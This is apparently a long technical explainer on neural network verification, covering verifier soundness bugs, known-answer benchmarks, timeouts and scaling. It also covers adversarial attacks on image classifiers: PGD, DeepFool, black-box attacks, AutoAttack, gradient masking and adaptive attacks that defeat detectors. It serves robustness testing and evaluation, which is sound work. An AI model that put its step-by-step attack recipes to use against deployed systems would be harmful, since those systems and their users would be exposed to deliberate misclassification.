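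This works only if the deployed order is known and fixed, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. If the order is not fixed, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. They also prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find that order. In practice, a company would have to fix its hardware, software and batch size, and verify again whenever one of them changed. Alternatively, it could use fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and so allows a firm limit on the rounding error. Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier of their own, so it is still unknown how much extra work either approach would take.

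### Bugs in the verifier

α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. The library supports average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with the patch's average. Its code was correct only if the step from one patch to the next equalled the width of a patch. For other networks, it returned invalid bounds without any warning. NeuralSAT used the same library and produced false proofs on the same networks. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, discovered the error, and the library's developers have fixed it.

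Another bug affected how a verifier combined its results for the different wrong classes. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) found that a popular verifier, which they do not name, returned only the result for the last wrong class it checked. It could find a counterexample for the class "3", then rule out the class "9", and report the network as robust. This happened only when a preliminary step based on mixed-integer programming was switched on, and the developers have since fixed it.

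A wrong verdict can go unnoticed for some time. At the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every question about a set of vision transformers. No other tool had found a counterexample to contradict these results, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

### Tests with known answers

SoundnessBench addresses this by planting counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks on random data to misclassify chosen points near the edge of a perturbation set by only a small margin, and to resist PGD attacks everywhere else. Ordinary adversarial training did not achieve this because learning to resist new attacks kept undoing the resistance to earlier ones, so they trained on the attack results of the last 300 rounds together.

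Afterwards, they attacked the networks again with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that these attacks missed. In the two networks they examined more closely, these counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from the region where the network answers correctly. The benchmark also contains 260 questions without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot assume every claimed proof is false. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the version used in the 2025 competition, every question had a counterexample.

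The false proofs were concentrated in a few types of network (counts converted from the published percentages):

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | vision transformers, tanh networks |
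| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

The zeros should be read with some caution, because a verifier that leaves a question unresolved cannot give a false proof. Neither PyRAT nor the newer Marabou could read the vision transformers, and on the average-pooling networks, neither proved any of the 40 questions that had no planted counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. When they shrank the perturbation set and the bounds on the neurons, the benchmark exposed the error only once the reduction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. When they made the verifiers skip some of the new cases at each branch-and-bound step, the benchmark exposed the error only once the share skipped reached 38% to 45%. They take these results as evidence that the benchmark works, but a verifier that silently skipped a tenth of its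 cases would probably have passed.

SAT ReLU tests both kinds of wrong verdict. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 100 logical formulas, each a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Fifty have a solution, meaning a choice of true and false values that meets every condition, and the other 50 have none. Ladner and colleagues describe how he turned each formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 per variable. One output checks the conditions and the other rules out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Two units per variable are enough to rule these out, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the correct verdict is known in advance. The competition does not yet use these known answers for scoring, though the organisers plan to explore doing so.

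Troxell and colleagues concentrated on questions where the correct verdict is "robust". One of their designs starts with layers that turn every input in the perturbation set into the same point. Whatever comes after those layers, the output cannot change. Another design uses mixed-integer programming to compute the exact distance at which a network first fails, then sets ε slightly below it. They ran five verifiers on 225 questions, with 600 seconds for each:

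| Verifier | Proven | Falsely refuted | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Many of the false refutations came from numerical tolerances, for example when ε was 99.9% of the exact distance. For the example network, that would mean ε = 0.4995 and a worst margin of 0.001. Questions on which every network is robust cannot reveal false proofs, so Troxell and colleagues found the bug with the last alternative in a separate test, where they set ε slightly above the exact distance.

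Some of the known answers are less certain than others. For 22 questions about polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically for a failure from 50 starting points and treated the network as robust if they found none. The answers to the 31 questions based on exact distances depend on an optimiser, which has its own rounding errors.

### Wrong answers at the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. On the regular track, they list 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, and its developer, David Shriver, reports that the late bug in its counterexamples contributed to its poor result. The other five tools are not listed. The count combines false verdicts with missing counterexamples, so NeuralSAT's 94 cannot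 be read as 94 false proofs.

The count also misses errors. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports a proof if the range it observes contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, yet the competition credits the tool with 204 proven questions. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool submits a valid counterexample.

For 2026, the organisers tightened the rules for such counterexamples. They had previously accepted small violations of the stated conditions, which could make two contradictory answers count as correct. For example, at ε = 0.499995 the example network is robust, with a worst margin of 0.00001, but the point (0.5, 0), just 0.000005 outside the perturbation set, produces a tie. With a small tolerance on the inputs, one tool could prove robustness while another submitted this point as a counterexample.

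Under the new rule, the input must lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on that input, using a fixed version of standard software on a CPU. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample exactly, the refutation is correct and overrides any claimed proof. If the output misses those conditions by no more than 0.0001, as it does for the point (0.499995, 0), the tool still earns full points, but its answer does not count against tools that reported a proof. The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a verdict very close to the boundary could still change with different software.

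### Checking a proof

Some verifiers can write out their proof for a separate, simpler program to check. For the example network at ε = 0.4, the proof would list the three cases from branch and bound and justify the bound in each. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole perturbation set and that each bound follows from its justification. It would detect a missing case regardless of which bug caused it.

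Larger networks can require very many cases, so their proofs can become very long. Zhou and colleagues point out that each existing proof-producing method also works with only one verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof applies to the network as defined mathematically, so it would not have exposed the backdoors that react to numerical precision.

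Running a second verifier requires no new technology, but the two tools need to be independent. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because they shared a library, auto_LiRPA, which SuperSimple also uses. The second tool must also be strong enough to settle the same questions. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT proved 396 fewer questions than the winner, α,β-CROWN, so PyRAT would not have confirmed at least 20% of α,β-CROWN's proofs.

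A less demanding check is to attack inputs that a verifier has already declared proven. A successful attack shows that something is wrong, but failed attacks offer limited reassurance, because millions of attack steps failed to find the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench. In a related check, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the values stay within the computed bounds. If a verifier claimed that the first unit of the example network never exceeds 0.3 at ε = 0.4, running the network on (0.4, 0) would expose the error, because the unit gives 0.4 there.

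Attacks can also detect differences in deployment if they run on the deployed system with its actual hardware, precision and batch size. For the backdoored digit networks, an ordinary accuracy test would have been enough. In an environment that activated the backdoor, it would have shown 0.11% instead of 98.11%.

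## When a proof is out of reach

Engineers also have to decide what to do when the verifier returns no verdict. Khedher and colleagues move on to adversarial attacks when a model is too complex for formal evaluation or its inputs have too many dimensions. Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, which describes guidelines from the same French programme, adds that the available tools may be incompatible with the model and that there may be no formal specification to prove. Because of these obstacles, the paper covers only testing.

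More time can help when a search is slow, but not when the tool cannot read the network, the graphics processor has run out of memory, or nobody can write down the property. All of these can end in a verdict of "unknown", so it helps to check how long the verifier ran before returning it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) did this for a set of verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds per question. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to the limit and were timeouts. Almost a third came in the first seconds because many verifiers rejected the question, so doubling the limit would not have helped with those.

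### Why some searches take too long

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, and cites this result to explain why some of its queries end without a verdict.

The logical formulas behind the SAT ReLU benchmark show why verification is difficult. The condition "A or B or not C" fails only when C is true and both A and B are false. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network that adds up one such unit per condition therefore outputs zero exactly when all the conditions hold. With two more units per variable to rule out values between 0 and 1, a formula with 100 variables and 500 conditions needs only 700 units. A verifier that could settle every such network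 quickly could also solve every such formula quickly, and nobody has found a method that does.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. It means that some questions will be beyond any known method, but it doesn't show which ones. At the 2026 competition, four tools settled all 100 SAT ReLU questions, with a limit of about 100 seconds each.

The number of undecided neurons is a better guide. A hundred of them allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, which would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to check at a million cases per second. Searches usually stop far earlier because a single good bound can settle many cases at once. Verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to slow the growth of the search (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, 2026).

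The parameter count is much less informative, as the example network shows. At (0, 0) with ε = 0.4, both units are undecided and the proof needed three cases. At (1, 0) with the same ε, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between 0.2 and 1.8, so both units are active and f = 1 − 2x1. This is negative on the whole square, so the network always chooses the other class. If that class is correct, the margin is 2x1 − 1, which is at least 0.2, and the proof needs no splitting.

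It is also possible to make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called ReluSplitter that does this by turning decided neurons into undecided ones. On the square around (1, 0), for instance, the output of the first unit can be rewritten as

x1 + x2 = 1 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

Both new units receive values between −0.8 and 0.8, so both are undecided. The network gives the same answers as before, but the best bound from the linear relaxation falls from 0.2 to −0.2, so the verifier has to start splitting.

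If a counterexample exists, the order in which a verifier visits the cases also affects how soon it finds one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) presents a method that starts with the cases that look most likely to contain a counterexample. This can keep the search in the wrong part of the tree, so a second version sometimes tries less likely cases as well. Such methods mainly help with fragile inputs on which the verifier would otherwise time out.

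### Operations the tool does not support

A verifier needs a bounding rule for each operation in the network. Agate, for example, had no rule for operations whose output size depends on the input. SobolBox returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 inputs.

The simplest remedy is to try another tool. If none works, the engineer can replace the operation, but the proof then applies to the altered network. One competition benchmark tests whether a neural controller keeps a small drone stable. Its proposers trained a ReLU network to imitate the drone's physics, which removed the trigonometric functions from the problem. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 questions, but the proofs are about the imitated physics, so how well they carry over to the drone depends on how accurate the imitation is.

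### Running out of memory

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies GPU memory as the practical limit on bound propagation. Standard programs keep the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single GPU.

The coefficients can take up far more memory than the weights. For an image with 3,072 inputs and a layer with 16,384 units, a linear bound on every unit requires about 50 million coefficients, or 0.2 gigabytes in single precision. The verifier needs both upper and lower bounds, which doubles this to 0.4 gigabytes. If it works on 60 branch-and-bound cases at once, this layer alone takes about 24 gigabytes, which is all the memory on the GPU that most teams used in 2026. By comparison, the 138 million weights of VGG16, an image classifier, take up less than 0.6 gigabytes.

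For the larger networks, Agate's developer worked on fewer cases at once, which saves memory but takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead spread the matrices over several GPUs, using two techniques developed for training large models.

### Properties nobody can write down

Some properties are clear but could not be expressed directly in the first version of the VNN-LIB file format. For example, a database estimator should never predict fewer matches for a larger input, and checking this requires comparing two runs of the same network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports such comparisons.

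Some requirements are hard to state mathematically, even in a better format. "The car recognises pedestrians in any weather" would require a mathematical description of every image that shows a pedestrian. One alternative is to train a second network to generate the image changes. A competition benchmark uses such a generator to slant handwritten digits. The benchmark joins the generator to the classifier, so the verifier searches over the generator's settings instead of individual pixels. Six tools settled all 72 questions, but their proofs cover only the distortions that the generator can produce.

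The sentence benchmark has a similar gap. It encloses the rewordings of a sentence in a box, but a new rewording may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Choosing a substitute like this requires a judgement about the application that no verifier can check.

### A decision for each input

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them easier to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracies and timeouts. The last column adds the two to give the range for the true robust accuracy:

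| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
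| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

Of the 60,000 questions, 2,994 timed out, almost half of them on one network. Declaring that network too complex for formal evaluation would have discarded verdicts on more than 8,500 images. All six networks had some images that took less than 10 seconds and others that were still unresolved after 1,000. This is the practical reason for attacking only the unresolved images.

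The other two pairs of ranges also overlap, so the proofs alone don't show whether the standard or the wide network is more robust in any of the three cases. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the overlap is less than half a percentage point, and settling a few dozen more images might be enough to separate the ranges.

Perhaps surprisingly, the larger ε led to fewer timeouts, probably because training for a larger ε pushes a network harder towards behaviour that simple bounds can capture. It also lowers accuracy, which drops from about 84% to 57% on CIFAR-10.

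### Setting a time budget

The 2,994 timeouts took 832 hours of computing, almost 35 days, and produced no verdict. A reasonable time limit depends on the networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* allowed only 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. About 1% of queries timed out for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, 1.6% for traffic signs, and 5% for a network that guides aircraft along a taxiway. On Kaulen's networks, some images needed more than 100 seconds.

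An engineer can find a suitable time limit by running the verifier on a small random sample of inputs with a long limit and recording how long each verdict takes. If nearly all the verdicts come within a minute, a 20-minute limit mostly adds computing time.

Whether the timed-out images are worth more computing time also depends on the requirement. If the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 must be robust on 65% of the test images, it already passes, with 66.04% proven. If it must be robust on 75%, it fails even if every timed-out image turns out to be robust, because that would only bring the total to 72.62%. More computing time is useful only if the requirement lies between these two figures.

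If time runs out, a proof for a smaller ε may still be possible. In the example network at (0, 0), intervals prove robustness for every ε below 0.25, and the linear relaxation proves it for every ε below one third. An engineer who has no time to split cases at ε = 0.4 can therefore give a proof for ε = 0.33, as long as the report states the smaller value.

Prediction can also save time. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained models to predict which runs would time out, and stopped those runs early. This cut total running time by 64% on average, while the number of certified inputs stayed about the same. A wrong prediction can stop a run that would have reached a verdict, but it cannot create a false proof.

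Better algorithms and settings shorten verification runs. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added a method that removes parts of a case once they are settled. According to the team's statement in Kaulen and colleagues' report on that year's competition, the method more than halved the problem size and running time on some questions about controller stability. In 2026, Kaulen and Hoos presented work on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically, which could help engineers who don't have settings prepared by experts.

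### How far proofs reach for image networks

The 2026 competition included some large networks, and α,β-CROWN obtained these results on them and on several smaller ones:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Lattice networks, synthetic | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
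| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet verifiers found a proof for every question about it. Some of those questions allow only one pixel to change, which should leave most neurons fixed as either active or inactive. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input set directly. Neither result means that verifiers can prove robustness for every network of that size.

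Training strongly affects whether a verifier can prove a network robust. The residual networks were trained with linear relaxation, which makes their robustness easier to prove. The traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, appear to have had only ordinary training. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 questions about them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. Ordinarily trained networks are often so fragile that an attack quickly finds a counterexample. Networks that resist attacks but were not trained for verifiability are harder to judge, because the tools may find neither a counterexample nor a proof.

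Transformers are also hard to verify because they use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two scores a and b, the first weight is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). If both scores lie between −1 and 1, the true range of this weight is about 0.12 to 0.88. Interval arithmetic bounds the top and bottom of the fraction separately and gives 0.07 to 3.69, although the weight can never exceed 1. Rewriting the formula as 1/(1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ) gives the exact range for two scores, but a transformer combines many scores and multiplies the resulting weights by other uncertain values. Softmax is also curved, so it can't be split into exactly linear cases the way ReLU can.

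PyRAT and several other tools enclose sets of values in zonotopes, shapes built from a centre and a list of directions. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) explain in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that ordinary zonotopes cannot approximate softmax closely. More flexible versions can, but computing their bounds has so far required mixed-integer programs, whose running time grows exponentially. Winninger and colleagues try to avoid these programs with a different kind of optimisation.

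The competition's vision transformers were also easier to verify than standard ones. Their proposers replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values using statistics of the current input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. α,β-CROWN still proved only 61.5% of the questions at ε = 1/255. ACT claimed proofs for all 200. However, this benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs, like those Marabou gave for vision transformers in 2023, because most of the fragile images were filtered out.

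### What remains untouched for language models

Two publications from September 2026 address language models directly. One of them, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), takes findings about how a transformer works on one input and extends them to a neighbourhood of that input. Its experiments range from a 1,218-parameter transformer to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. A guarantee about a model's internal workings near one input is useful for research, but it does not show that the model's answers stay correct.

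The other is *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*, by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen. An abstract domain is the kind of shape that a verifier uses to enclose values. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT.

GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards, but model size is only part of the problem. An attacker can add words to a prompt as well as change it slightly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token additions. A verifier can enclose the numerical representations of these additions in a continuous set, but that set also contains points that match no text. The model may fail at those points even if it handles every real prompt correctly.

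The output is even harder to specify. A classifier gives one of a fixed set of answers, so a verifier can compare their scores. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, with each token fed back in as input, and two answers with different wording can both be correct. To prove that a chatbot never gives dangerous medical advice, someone would first have to define "dangerous medical advice" as a condition on sequences of tokens.

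None of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 competition's regular track covers generated text. The one benchmark that uses sentences includes questions put to medical chatbots, but the verifier checks only the small classifier, not the language model that turns the sentences into numbers.

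## Testing by attack

When a verifier leaves an image unresolved, an engineer can still attack the network at that image. An attack searches the perturbation set for the input with the lowest margin. While a verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin, an attack computes an upper bound, because the smallest margin cannot be higher than any margin the attack finds.

### Projected gradient descent

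Most attacks use the gradient, a list showing how fast the margin would change if each input value increased slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps along it:

x ← P(x − η · sign(∇margin(x))).

Here ∇margin(x) is the gradient at the current input, and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction for each coordinate (+1, −1 or 0), so even a pixel with a tiny slope moves by the full η. This suits an ℓ∞ limit, under which every pixel can change by up to ε. P projects the result back into the perturbation set, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each pixel. If ε is 8/255 and η is 2/255, a pixel reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction, and P cancels the fifth. Khedher and colleagues leave the sign function out of their PGD formula, so a developer who follows it gets steps that shrink with the gradient.

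Many versions raise the cross-entropy, which training a classifier normally lowers, instead of lowering the margin directly. The search starts at the original input or at a random point in the set. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original input.

### A stalled attack

At ε = 0.6, the example network has a worst margin of −0.2, but PGD started at the original input (0, 0) finds no failure. Both units receive exactly 0 at that input, and ReLU has a corner at 0, so it has no single slope there. If the software takes the slope at 0 to be 0, the whole gradient is zero and the attack stays at (0, 0), where the margin is 1, however many steps it takes.

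From a random start, the result depends on which units are active. The diagonals of the square divide it into four equal triangles:

| Active units at the start | Gradient of the margin | End point | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (left triangle) | (0, 0) | the starting point | 1 |
| First only (top) | (−1, −1) | (0.6, 0.6) | −0.2 |
| Second only (bottom) | (−1, 1) | (0.6, −0.6) | −0.2 |
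| Both (right) | (−2, 0) | the right-hand edge | −0.2 |

A uniformly random start therefore stalls with probability 1/4, and n independent starts all stall with probability 1/4ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for five starts and about one in a million for ten. Random sampling without gradient steps does much worse, because counterexamples make up only about 9% of the square.

In a real network, nobody knows what share of starts leads nowhere. If it is close to 100%, restarting a hundred times hardly helps.

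### DeepFool

DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes, and does not need an ε. It treats the network as linear around the current input, which makes the shortest route to the boundary easy to calculate:

step = −margin(x) · ∇margin(x) / ‖∇margin(x)‖²,

where ‖∇margin(x)‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. DeepFool repeats this until the answer changes. With several classes, it heads for whichever boundary looks closest.

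At the point (0.3, 0.1), the example network has a margin of 0.4 and a gradient of (−2, 0). DeepFool's step is (0.2, 0), which reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.1). From (0.1, 0.3), where the margin is 0.6 and the gradient is (−1, −1), DeepFool steps to (0.4, 0.6), about 0.42 away in a straight line. The boundary point (0.5, 0.3) is only 0.4 away, but DeepFool doesn't find it because the second unit is inactive at the starting point and so doesn't contribute to the gradient. At (0, 0), the formula divides by zero.

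The distance DeepFool finds can therefore be longer than the true minimum but never shorter. If it is smaller than ε, measured in the same way, the engineer has a counterexample. If it is larger, a counterexample may still exist within ε.

### Attacks that need only the outputs

PGD and DeepFool are white-box attacks, which need the network's weights to compute gradients. Black-box attacks send inputs to the network and use only its outputs.

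Score-based attacks see the score or probability of every class. One of them, ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), estimates the slope for each input value by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower value:

slope ≈ (margin with the value raised by h − margin with it lowered by h) / 2h.

Estimating the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries, so ZOO updates randomly chosen pixels instead. In the example network at (0, 0), with h = 0.1, the margin is 0.8 on the right and 1 on the left, so the estimated slope for x1 is −1. ZOO therefore moves right and finds the counterexample that PGD missed from the same starting point. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a wrong answer, without estimating gradients.

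Decision-based attacks use only the network's predicted class. The Boundary attack starts from an image of random pixels that the network assigns to a different class from the original image. It then moves this image closer to the original while keeping it on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

| Attack | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, DeepFool | weights and gradients |
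| ZOO, Square Attack | class scores for chosen inputs |
| Boundary | the predicted class for chosen inputs |
| Transfer | the predicted class, to check the result |

A transfer attack runs a white-box attack on a similar network and tries the resulting images on the target.

Khedher and colleagues recommend white-box attacks for finding weaknesses during development and black-box attacks for simulating an outsider before deployment. But an engineer who has the weights should use both kinds at either stage. An attacker who obtains the weights can defeat a network that withstands only black-box attacks, and a black-box attack can succeed where a white-box one fails, as the example at (0, 0) shows.

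### AutoAttack

PGD's result depends on settings the user has to choose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed many overestimates of robustness on poor settings and built AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune.

Their first change was to the step size. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and checks its progress at preset points. With a budget of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. APGD halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.

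The second change was to the loss. Cross-entropy converts scores into probabilities, and when a network is very confident, the computer can round the probability of the correct class to exactly 1 and the others to 0, which makes the gradient zero. Multiplying all scores in the example network by 1,000 would change none of its answers, but it would raise the margin at (0.3, 0.1) from 0.4 to 400. The wrong class would then have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which single precision stores as zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network with nearly this problem. Almost all of its gradient entries were zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant.

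They therefore also use a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If "stop" scores 7.1, "speed limit" 5.3 and "yield" 2.6, this ratio is 1.8/4.5 = 0.4, and multiplying all three scores by a thousand doesn't change it.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks, the best version of ordinary PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and to 50.42% when it lowered the margin directly. Switching to APGD while keeping cross-entropy lowered the average only from 54.84% to 54.00%.

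AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD with cross-entropy;
- APGD with a version of the ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary, as DeepFool does, and also aims at nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For all but two networks, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

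More recent results also show that testing with PGD alone is not enough. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with one method had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at ε = 8/255.

Combining attacks helps because each finds counterexamples that the others miss. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that is allowed to change only a few pixels, and compares it with a version of the AutoAttack ensemble for the same task. On CIFAR-10, the new attack broke 455 inputs that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that the new attack missed. For one network, with a limit of 20 changed pixels, accuracy fell to 35.2% under the ensemble, 34.8% under the new attack, and 31.9% under the two combined.

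### Gradient masking

A network with masked gradients is still fragile, but its gradients don't help an attack find the counterexamples. Suppose the example network first rounded both inputs to the nearest hundredth. The rounded values stay the same when an input moves slightly, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD therefore stalls from practically every random start, even though the worst margin at ε = 0.6 is still −0.2.

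Khedher and colleagues list gradient masking among the defences for the third stage of their pipeline. That is bad advice for a pipeline that checks its repairs by attack, because a masked network could pass the second test without being any more robust.

Masking can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. Some networks' predictions were so confident that rounding turned the gradients to zero, which made the networks look far more robust to the attacks than they were. A version of Croce and Hein's ratio loss, modified to work with two classes instead of the three or more that the original needs, solved the problem.

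Several signs suggest that an attack is too weak:

- Accuracy under attack rises, or fails to fall, as ε grows. The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one, so the true value can only fall or stay the same. On one ballot network, APGD's results did not fall steadily with ε.
- Accuracy stays above chance at ε = 0.5, with pixels from 0 to 1. An attacker can then turn every image into the same plain grey, and the network has to give all of them the same answer.
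- A black-box attack or random sampling finds counterexamples that the gradient attack missed.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or restarts, which means that it had not finished searching.
- Many entries of the gradient are exactly zero.

PGD started at (0, 0) on the example network shows the first sign, because it finds no failure at any ε, including 0.6 and 6.

Software can run some of these checks automatically. In *Auto-ART* (2026), a test of whether the attack had converged flagged 11 of 12 setups known to have masked gradients. With only 12 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 100%.

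### Attacks designed for one defence

Even a good standard attack can fail against an unusual defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of a particular defence.

Some defences add a detector, which rejects inputs that look manipulated. The attacker then needs an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Suppose a detector for the example network rejects every input with x1 above 0.55. At ε = 0.6, PGD moves towards x1 = 0.6, so the detector rejects all its final results and the system looks safe. An attacker who knows about the detector stops at (0.52, 0), where the margin is −0.04.

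Other defences change the input before it reaches the classifier, and the change may have no useful gradient. The attacker can run the real defence but compute the gradient as if the change were a smoother function, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For the rounding step above, ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient is enough. If a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, so that the attack's steps work against most of the random outcomes.

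*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises how such attacks have defeated many defences at a time. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in an early study. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers weakened or defeated all seven. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues weakened or defeated thirteen defences published since 2018, even though the defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

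In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work has shown to be ineffective. They note that researchers rarely get credit for breaking a single defence, and so tend to look for a weakness that many defences share. An unbroken defence may therefore never have been seriously attacked by an outsider.

### What recent evaluations have found

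The sharpest falls in recent years have been among purifiers, which try to remove the perturbation before classification. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails on such systems. The many denoising steps make gradients vanish or explode, computing the gradients takes a lot of memory, and the added noise makes the results random.

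DiffPure's developers reported 71.29% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2022. A better evaluation in 2023 found 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure's accuracy at 45.83% by computing the full gradient and averaging over many runs. The last test used only 512 images, so sampling error could shift its result by about four percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the 25-point drop from the 2022 figure.

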